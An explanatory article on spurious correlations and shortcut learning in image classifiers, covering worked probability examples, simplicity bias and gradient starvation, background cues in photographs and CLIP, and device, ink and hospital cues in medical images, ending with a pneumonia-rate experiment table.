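# Spurious correlations in image classifiers and how visualisation reveals them

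## How a classifier comes to rely on an incidental feature

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as sheep and cows, or healthy and diseased chest X-rays. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the pictures and a category label that holds in the examples the program learned from, even though the feature is neither the thing labelled nor evidence of it. Classifiers readily learn such links, so they can give the right answer from the wrong evidence, for instance by detecting grass instead of sheep. Accuracy figures often don't reveal the problem, so researchers have developed ways to show what evidence a classifier uses, from synthesised images to heatmaps laid over a single picture.

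### Training on average error

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in an image's pixels and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each category. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. With two categories, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2.94 means odds of 19 to 1.

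The weights come from a training set, a collection of images with labels attached. For each image a loss function measures how poor the output was. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Training then looks for the weights *W* that minimise the average, which Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, write as

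L(*W*) = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*yᵢ*, f(*xᵢ*; *W*)),

where *N* is the number of images, *xᵢ* an image, *yᵢ* its label, f the network and ℓ the loss. The search goes in small steps: take a handful of images, compute how the loss would change with each weight, nudge every weight in the direction that lowers it, repeat. Nothing in the formula mentions which part of the picture the answer ought to come from.

To check the result, developers hold back a test set of images not used in training. They usually split one collection at random, so the test images come from the same source as the training images.

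The core feature is the one meant to decide the label, such as the animal's body or the size of the heart. A cue is an incidental feature that is correlated with the label, such as grass, a ruler or a pacemaker. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue in place of the core feature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) identify shortcuts as rules that work on the training set and on a test set from the same source, but fail on images that differ systematically from both.

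Some cues, such as a mark identifying the hospital on a chest X-ray, have no bearing on the label. Others are weak but real evidence. Sheep graze on grass, so it is sensible to take grass into account when identifying the animal in a blurred photograph. Such context becomes a shortcut when a classifier relies on it so heavily that it overrides the evidence from the animal itself. For this reason, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, score a network's reliance on a cue relative to that of the statistically best classifier, which may itself use the cue somewhat.

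### A cue at 95% and a core feature at 85%

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of images from two classes, A and B. Every image contains a cue and a core feature, each of which points to one of the classes. The cue points to the true class in 95% of images. The core feature does so in 85%, because some animals are half hidden and some hearts are borderline. Given the label, errors in the two are independent.

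The log-likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence add. A cue that points to A is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely in an image of class A as in one of class B, and ln 19 = 2.94. For the core feature, the ratio is 0.85/0.15 = 5.67, and ln 5.67 = 1.73. When both point to A, the total is 4.68 and the probability of A is 99%. When the cue points to A and the core feature to B, the total is 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21 and the probability of A is still 77%. The best possible classifier therefore follows the cue whenever the two conflict, though with less confidence than when they agree.

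Counting images gives the same result. Out of 10,000, the two features conflict in 1,850. The cue is right in 1,425 of these and the core feature in 425, so a classifier that trusted the core feature would make 1,000 more errors. What happens outside the training data depends entirely on the cue:

| Test images | Accuracy when following the cue | Accuracy when following the core feature |
|---|---|---|
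| Same source (cue matches label in 95%) | 95% | 85% |
| Cue uninformative (matches in 50%) | 50% | 85% |
| Cue always points the wrong way | 0% | 85% |

The classifier learns the shortcut because the cue is too reliable in the data and the objective measures only average error. A better network or longer training would not fix this, since the rule that scores 95% is the correct solution to the problem as set. A test set from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut would score ten percentage points higher than the other rule and a developer comparing them would choose it.

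Colored MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green, and the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Because some labels are deliberately wrong, a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time, while colour matches the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network on it in the standard way and got 91.1% accuracy in training. On test images where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell to 23.7%. The same kind of network reached 73.0% when trained on grey images, so it could learn the digits' shapes when colour was unavailable.

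In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, the core feature had no such disadvantage. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than chance once the shapes moved. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all separated the training images, and nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended feature. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, could not have used location here because of the way it is built. The shortcuts a network can learn therefore depend on its architecture as well as its training data.

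### Why networks lean on easy features

In the 95%/85% example, the classifier relies on the cue because the cue predicts the label better than the core feature does. But predictive power is not the only factor, and classifiers often rely on a cue even when the core feature is more reliable.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on artificial data in which a single cut on one feature separated the classes with 95% accuracy. Each of the other features could separate the classes perfectly, but only with six cuts, because the classes alternated in seven bands. The trained networks scored about 95% and relied on the simple feature alone. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the experimenters scrambled that feature. When it was removed from the data, the same networks learned the banded features and reached 100%.

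The same paper also tests images that stack a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or a truck, where each half alone determines the label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged. Yet one of those networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. The tendency to rely on the simplest workable rule is called simplicity bias. The finding may be less absolute than this suggests. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same task, the top-ranked internal features of trained networks do respond to the photograph, so a network may contain information that does not affect its answers.

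Part of the explanation is a mechanism that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation. With cross-entropy, an image's push on the weights is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong label. In the worked example, that probability starts at 0.5 for every image. If the network learns the cue first, up to log-odds of 2.94, the push drops to 0.05 on the 95% of images where the cue is right and rises to 0.95 on the rest, for an average of 0.095. The pressure to learn the core feature is then about a fifth of what it was, although the core feature is as informative as before. If the cue matched the label on every image, the pressure would keep shrinking towards zero.

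Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified model with two coupled features of unequal strength. In a small demonstration, they shifted a cloud of points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, and the network stopped using the vertical axis. Longer training and several standard remedies against overfitting did not change this.

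All this requires the network to learn the cue first, and measurements suggest that it commonly does. Fazla and Hashemi tracked a network as it trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, by feeding it the bird and the background separately. The logits from the background settled much faster than those from the bird. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise reports that a network learned a digit's colour at the start of training and that the digit itself became dominant only later.

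LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a two-layer network under ordinary training learns a spurious cue before the core feature. The core feature is whether two inputs agree, so neither input alone predicts the label. The cue is a single input that usually matches the label. At first the weights on both features grow by a similar factor per step, but the cue has a far larger head start. Once the cue lets the network classify most examples with confidence, it exponentially suppresses the growth of the core feature. The trained network is almost always right when the cue matches the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the cue were absent.

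The proof relies on the strong assumption that exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. In simulations where exceptions were common enough, the network learned the core feature later in training, but it still kept the cue in a separate group of neurons.

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They held the core feature at 90% predictivity and made a less predictive cue more available by amplifying its signal. With enough amplification, networks relied on the cue much more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. A related test used pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A standard image network favoured the larger shape, even when it was the worse predictor. This matters for photographs,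 where the background usually covers more pixels than the animal. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown in a setting that didn't match their type.

Purely linear models showed little of this bias in those experiments, and the paper proves that a simplified linear network has none. But *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that even when a linear rule on the core feature solves a task perfectly, standard training can produce models that depend more on an amplified cue than on that feature. These models used the cue wherever it worked and memorised the exceptions. The paper attributes this to the tendency of standard training to push the decision boundary as far as possible from the training examples, which is easier when the signal is strong.

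More data helps in some circumstances. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as if it selected the rule that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits that describe the rule plus *N* times the extra bits per label due to its errors, where *N* is the number of training images. With few images, a crude colour rule has the lowest total. As *N* grows, a rule based on the digit's shape overtakes it, because the bits saved by greater accuracy outnumber the extra bits needed to describe the rule. With still more data, a network can switch to intricate watermarks that are predictive in training and useless elsewhere. Across the paper's experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. By the same reasoning, more data would not help in the 95%/85% example, because the simpler feature is also the more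 predictive one.

The training procedure also matters, and simplicity bias can protect against reliance on an incidental feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a telltale pixel to images of digits and compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer and faster method that learns strong and weak features at the same pace. When the pixel was faint, the classifier trained with gradient descent relied on the digit for longer and did better on images without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. An incidental cue's advantage therefore depends on its signal being strong and easy to extract, which is often true of backgrounds.

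### Measuring the reliance

In a balanced test set, the cue is equally common in every class, so it carries no information about the class. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) use both a balanced test set and one that keeps the training correlation. They also train classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images contain the cue, such as a pacemaker, so that the strength of the spurious correlation is known.

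Medical studies often report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The best rule from the worked example has an AUROC of 0.98 on images from the training source and 0.675 on a balanced test set, where its accuracy is exactly 50%. The two measures differ because the core feature still shifts the logit among images with the same cue, which improves the ranking without changing any answers. A classifier can therefore have an AUROC above 0.5 on balanced data even if all its decisions follow the cue.

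As Weng and colleagues point out, another weakness of comparing real images with and without a cue is that the two groups may differ in other ways. Patients with and without a pacemaker surely do, and those differences, rather than the cue, could cause a gap in performance.

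## Grass, snow and other backgrounds in photographs

People usually explain shortcuts with examples about backgrounds, such as a classifier that labels an empty field as sheep or fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Both examples began as demonstrations on a handful of pictures. Researchers have since confirmed the effect in controlled experiments, but its size varies greatly with the model, the animal and the test method.

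### The sheep and the cow

The sheep example seems to go back to a March 2018 post on AI Weirdness (2018), the blog of Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics. Microsoft Azure's image-labelling service had tagged sheep in photographs of green fields that contained none. It also labelled sheep as cats when they were indoors, as dogs when someone was holding them, and as flowers when they were painted orange. Shane argued that the software had attached the word "sheep" to the landscape because so many training photographs of sheep showed open grassland. That is plausible, but the post is a collection of funny mistakes and gives no count of the pictures tried, so it can't show how common the mistakes were. Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018) reprinted the post the same month, and the example later entered the research literature. Weng and colleagues, for instance, list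 grass for sheep among the "known examples" of shortcuts.

The cow on the beach comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They ran three photographs of cows through a commercial service, ClarifAI, and printed the top five labels for each. For a cow on an Alpine pasture the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one cow by the sea the labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", with no animal at all. For another the list included "mammal" but not "cow". The three pictures illustrate the paper's introduction, and its measurements concern something else. (The equally famous husky that a classifier took for a wolf because of the snow is a different case again, since researchers made that classifier bad on purpose.)

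### Camera traps at new locations

Beery and colleagues measured how well a classifier recognises wild animals in places that don't appear in its training images. Their photographs came from camera traps, which are cameras fixed in one spot and triggered by heat or motion. Each camera records nearly the same background every time, and no photographer chooses the framing.

The team picked 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images and 15 kinds of animal. They trained a standard network on 13,553 images from ten of the locations, then tested it on images taken at those ten on other days and on images from nine new ones. The error rate is the share of images for which the network's first answer was wrong:

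| What the classifier received | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped, counting a burst of frames as correct if any frame was | 5.52% | 12.06% |

Errors more than doubled at new locations in every row. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so a change in which animals turned up probably doesn't explain the increase. But each location had its own mix, so a background that identified the location also indicated which animals were likely there, and that kind of link fails at new locations.

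The background can't be the whole explanation. Cropping removed most of the scenery and cut the gap in error rates between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, but the relative increase in errors was even larger than with the full images. The new locations also differed in lighting, camera angle and sometimes type of flash, and cropping doesn't remove those differences. The study measures the overall effect of moving to a new location, which includes the change in scenery.

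For biologists, this was the practical problem. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) responded in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* with a two-stage system. A general detector first finds any animal, and a classifier trained on a small set of local labels then names it. The problem has persisted since the networks of 2018. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the dataset, together with photographs from the Serengeti, to test whether wildlife recognition carries over from one region to another.

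### Swapping the background

To isolate the background's effect, an experimenter has to change the background and leave the object alone. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that most image classifiers of the time were trained on. They grouped part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and called the result ImageNet-9. Then they cut the objects out and made several altered versions of each image.

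In one version, they covered the object with strips copied from the surrounding background. Networks trained only on these pictures classified about 40–50% of images correctly, both on other object-free pictures and on normal photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of this accuracy came from the size of the covered patch, which hints at the size of the object. Even a network trained on objects against black, with no scenery to learn from, scored about 23% on the object-free pictures. Most of the remaining accuracy must come from the scenery.

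To test whether ordinary classifiers use the information in backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a new background, taken from either the same class or a random one. Pasting leaves rough edges, which lower accuracy on their own. A ResNet-50, a common network design, scored 96.2% on the original images, 82.3% with new backgrounds from the same class and 76.3% with random ones. Since both pasted versions have rough edges, the 6-point difference between them is due to the background's class. The difference ranged from 6 to 14 points across networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, and from 13 to 22 for those trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller for the first group. Varying the size of the training set sixteenfold hardly changed it.

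The paper's most quoted figure is much larger. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. This is a worst case, because an object counts even if only one background in the collection has this effect. Still, a single background, an insect photograph with its insect removed, made the classifier label 52% of the other objects "insect".

### Waterbirds and the worst group

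ImageNet's backgrounds are correlated with its labels to an unknown degree. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset so that the degree would be known. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all others as landbirds, and pasted the birds onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of each type appears against the matching background. The test set is balanced between land and water backgrounds.

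Bird type and background together make four groups. The rarest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. On images with the same proportions as the training set, a classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report accuracy for each group and highlight the lowest, called the worst-group accuracy.

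With standard training, a ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% (weighted by the training proportions) and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so it had in effect memorised those exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. When training stopped after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, because the model labelled almost every bird in that group according to its background. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) likewise identifies waterbirds on land as the group where standard training fails.

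According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled as waterbirds in the benchmark are landbirds, which lowers the measured worst-group accuracy. The error is too small to explain a gap of 37 points, but it matters when comparing methods that differ by only a few points.

### When context becomes a fault

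Xiao and colleagues point out that human vision also relies on context, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. Their results show how much context can help a classifier. About 35% of their test images were classified correctly with the original background but incorrectly once the object was placed on a random one. A network they trained on random backgrounds was much less affected by changes of background, but it was also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

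More recent models also benefit from backgrounds. When Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed ImageNet objects on plain black, white or noise backgrounds in *How Far Is Too Far?*, accuracy fell by about 12–16 points. Given only the background, six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time, out of a thousand possible classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one. A classifier that ignored backgrounds would make more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

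Adding evidence as in the previous section helps to distinguish sensible use of the background from a fault. Suppose the visible animal favours "cow" by 999 to 1, and a beach counts against a cow by 19 to 1. The combined odds are still about 53 to 1 for a cow. If the animal is a dark blur that favours "cow" by only 3 to 1, the same beach reasonably changes the answer. A classifier is therefore at fault if the background changes its answer about an animal in plain view. Most ImageNet photographs show an object that people recognise easily, which is why Xiao and colleagues conclude that their models rely on backgrounds more than people do.

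Even a classifier that gives context the right weight will fail when used somewhere the correlation doesn't hold. A camera-trap classifier that has learned which species live at which site will do well until a new species moves in, and a survey ought to detect such arrivals. So whether relying on the background is a fault depends on both the classifier and the task.

### Large pre-trained models

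The networks described so far learned to assign labels from a fixed list, often using about a million images. Many current systems build on models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions using hundreds of millions or billions of pairs from the web. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases like "a photo of a flamingo" and picks the closest match, so it needs no training on the task itself. The variety in its training data might make backgrounds matter less.

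Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested this with real photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature site iNaturalist. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and, for each animal, kept one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. The resulting test is called CounterAnimal. That model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% on grass. Since the team used this model's failures to choose the pictures, its own gap is inflated, and the results for other models are more informative:

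| Model and training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 400 million pairs | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, 2 billion pairs | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger), 2 billion pairs | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (largest), 2 billion pairs | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
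| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| ConvNext-L, ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Five times as much data made almost no difference to the drop. Larger models and carefully filtered data roughly halved it. Wang and colleagues conclude that both make CLIP more robust, and report that this holds after allowing for each model's accuracy on common backgrounds. The improvement seems more modest when measured by error rates. The better models make fewer errors on both common and uncommon backgrounds, but in every row the error rate is still 1.7 to 1.9 times as high on the uncommon ones.

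The ImageNet models did well partly because the test was built from CLIP's weak spots and not theirs. Tests built from the weak spots of ImageNet models tend to favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025), which included 50 known ImageNet artefacts among its test cases, found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than simple classifiers, and that larger versions of CLIP were more robust still. However, CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words and with writing in the image. Each kind of model is weakest on the correlations in its own training data. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear version of CLIP, that training on captions gives no protection. If a background accompanies a caption often enough and takes up enough of the picture, the model learns to match the two.

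Researchers dispute how much of the CounterAnimal gap is due to backgrounds. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to find the animal in each photograph, greyed out everything else and ran CLIP again. If backgrounds caused the whole gap, it should have vanished, but it only shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. The animals in the "uncommon" photographs must therefore be harder to recognise even without their backgrounds.

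Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, located the evidence for CLIP's answers by blocking its use of one region of a picture at a time and recording how far the match with its chosen label fell. By this measure, the background drove only 6.23% of errors on the common backgrounds and 7.26% on the uncommon ones. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and some classes differed in pose as well as setting. This count probably understates the background's part. On grass, the label "polar bear" may lose the support that snow usually gives it, so the model chooses a similar animal using evidence from the animal's body. The method would not attribute that error to the background.

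Edited images show the same object in every setting, which avoids the problem of harder animals. For the COVAR benchmark, Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on these images than on untouched photographs, though the editing itself may account for some of the drop. The drop varied widely by class, from almost nothing for a few to more than 50 points for others.

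Bersch and colleagues have the widest recent comparison, with 35 models that include CLIP. They pasted objects into 1,137 scenes from which they had removed the original object, and ranked the pairings by the distance between the two objects' classes in trained classifiers' representations. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairings than for the most related. Every model showed a drop, which remained after the team controlled for the object's size and position. Since all these images are composites, rough edges can't explain the trend. Natural landscapes mostly interfered with recognition, but in some human surroundings accuracy rose as the pairing became less related. The result also depends on the definition of "related", because distances based on word meanings gave different curves.

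One of the models, a vision transformer, splits an image into small patches and combines them into one answer. In some of its errors, many patches still pointed to the right object, but the final answer was wrong. When the team re-ranked the answers using the patches, they recovered up to 5.7 points of accuracy on the images they had analysed. Most of the lost accuracy, though, came from images in which few patches pointed to the object.

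Larger models have made clear gains on the older tests. On ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds, the best network in the 2020 study scored 78.0%, while Rubinstein and colleagues report 91.9% for a large CLIP model, and 95.2% with everything but the object masked. On Waterbirds, the same model had a worst-group accuracy of 83.6%, against 72.9% for a smaller CLIP. Neither was trained on the artificial 95% split, which gives them an advantage in a comparison with Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0%. Any link they had learned between birds and backgrounds therefore came from the web. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found such a link in CLIP, which recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land.

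Models that answer questions about images in words often contain a CLIP-type component. Wang and colleagues tested two from 2023, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA 1.5, with 20 candidate labels per picture. Accuracy was 8.26 and 9.97 points lower on less common backgrounds than on common ones, but it was below 50% even on common backgrounds, so it had less room to fall. Rubinstein and colleagues list 73.3% for LLaVA 1.5 on a set of images with misleading backgrounds from another benchmark, ImageNet-D. CLIP scored 17.6% on the same images and 68.0% once they masked the backgrounds. Much stronger multimodal models have since replaced MiniGPT4 and LLaVA 1.5, and results for these 2023 models are a poor guide to the newer ones.

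*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images where the usual cues were strong and images where they were weak. Classes with a large accuracy gap between the two sets in one model tended to have a large gap in another, with an average correlation of 0.69. Replacing a classifier may therefore leave the same classes dependent on these cues, and the paper recommends checking each class that a user relies on. It also found that CLIP lost much of its robustness when its final layer was retrained on ImageNet, so a model trained on broad web data can still pick up the correlations of a narrower dataset.

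## Drains, rulers and hospital marks in medical images

Medical images contain many spurious cues because the care a patient receives often shows in them. These cues arise in four main ways. Doctors treat a disease with a device, such as a chest drain or pacemaker, that appears on later images. Patients too ill to leave their beds are X-rayed on portable machines. Clinicians mark or measure whatever worries them. Hospitals differ in how common a disease is among their patients, so anything that identifies the hospital also indicates how likely the disease is.

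Some studies show that a classifier could use a cue, for instance by training a network to detect it, but not that a classifier trained to diagnose a disease does use it. The best evidence of that comes from changing the cue in an image, or changing how the cue correlates with the disease in the training data, and checking whether the diagnoses change. Comparing real patients with and without the cue gives weaker evidence, because they also differ in other ways.

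### Chest drains and other devices

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show patients who have already been treated.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The cases without a drain matter most because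 an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with new networks. They trained on up to 24,000 images from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, and built three test sets from each of the two collections. Every test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without, and none of the images without a pneumothorax showed a drain. Only the share of pneumothorax images with a drain changed:

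| Pneumothorax images with a drain | AUROC on CheXpert | AUROC on NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised every score but only slightly narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows, from 10 to 8 points on CheXpert and from 17 to 16 on the NIH images.

A network that detected drains perfectly and used nothing else would score 1.0 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row. The real networks' scores fall well between these, so they must have learned something about the lungs. The table doesn't prove that they used drains, because a pneumothorax that needs a drain may also be easier to see.

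X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax give a better test, and *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) included some. The networks gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Pneumothoraces that are easier to see can't explain that result in patients who had none. The study compared different patients and did not edit drains in or out of images, so other signs of illness or treatment could still contribute, but this is much stronger evidence that the networks used the drain.

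How often drains appear is less certain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax images in their test set. If they compared cases with and without drains against the same negative images, the overall AUROC should be the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two groups. That average is 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.87, which would fit a share of about 60% better. In the annotations that Olesen and colleagues used, which cover 3,543 pneumothorax images from the same NIH collection, the share is 49.5% for men and 42.8% for women, and they warn that the studies disagree. Whichever figure is right, classifiers perform better on images with drains in both collections.

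Drains also help to explain why earlier studies found that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women, so a classifier that relies on drains should raise more false alarms among men. Olesen and colleagues found a significant difference in AUROC between the sexes when drains were as common as in the original data, but not after they equalised the frequency of drains. They concluded that the shortcut caused much of the gap.

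The same team found a cue that nobody had reported before. They grouped images by the network's internal features and compared the groups with the best and worst results. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the groups differed in how many images showed the cables of a heart monitor. The network did well on patients with atelectasis when cables were present and on patients without it when cables were absent:

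| Patients | Images with cables in the best group | Images with cables in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

These figures come from 100 images per group, labelled by the researchers, who are not radiologists. They suggest that the network treats the cables as a sign of atelectasis, but the team did not test this by changing the cables.

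Whether a visible device is a spurious cue depends on the label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a network that sorts X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. Its AUROC was 0.98 for abnormal images with metal hardware, against 0.91 overall. Hardware counts as an abnormality in that dataset, so detecting it is part of the task.

### Ink and rulers on skin

Dermatologists often examine moles through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. They may mark the skin around a suspicious spot with violet ink before an operation, and put a ruler or scale bar in the picture to record the spot's size. If they do this more often for melanomas than for harmless moles, a classifier trained on the pictures can use the ink and the ruler as cues for cancer.

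*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how ink affects a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that the markings raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles it classified correctly. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite the study as showing that added markings can reverse the network's answer.

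The lead author, Julia Winkler of Heidelberg University, and her colleagues later superimposed scale bars on dermoscopic images. According to the abstract in Physician's Weekly, the bars did not significantly change the network's sensitivity, the share of melanomas it detected. But four of the bars lowered its specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly classified as harmless, to between 0% and 43.9%.

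Two of the bars also made the network worse at telling melanomas from moles. With them, the AUROC fell significantly from 0.953 to between 0.520 and 0.848, and the lowest value is hardly better than guessing. If the bars had only raised every image's score by the same amount, specificity would have fallen but the AUROC would have stayed the same, because the ranking of the images would not have changed.

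Because the researchers added the marks themselves, these experiments show that the marks changed the network's answers, but not why. Melanoma scores may have risen because marks were more common in the training images of melanomas, but an unfamiliar object could also disrupt a network that had never learned to link marks with melanoma.

How much surgical ink affects a classifier depends on the classes it separates. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept images with surgical markings in its data. All the lesions needed surgery and none were benign, so the authors expected the markings to cause less trouble than they do when a network separates melanomas from moles. They still mention a theoretical risk that doctors outline the thicker, more suspicious-looking melanomas more often.

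### Hospitals with different rates of pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling there was also looser, with an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

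The team trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images pooled from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital it had trained on. The pooled score was inflated because the network could also raise it by telling the two hospitals apart, so the lower Indiana score does not by itself show a failure to carry over to a new hospital. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

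The team trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, because these tokens differ between hospitals.

A further experiment tested whether pneumonia classifiers use this information. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% in every set. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, then trained a network on each set:

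| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

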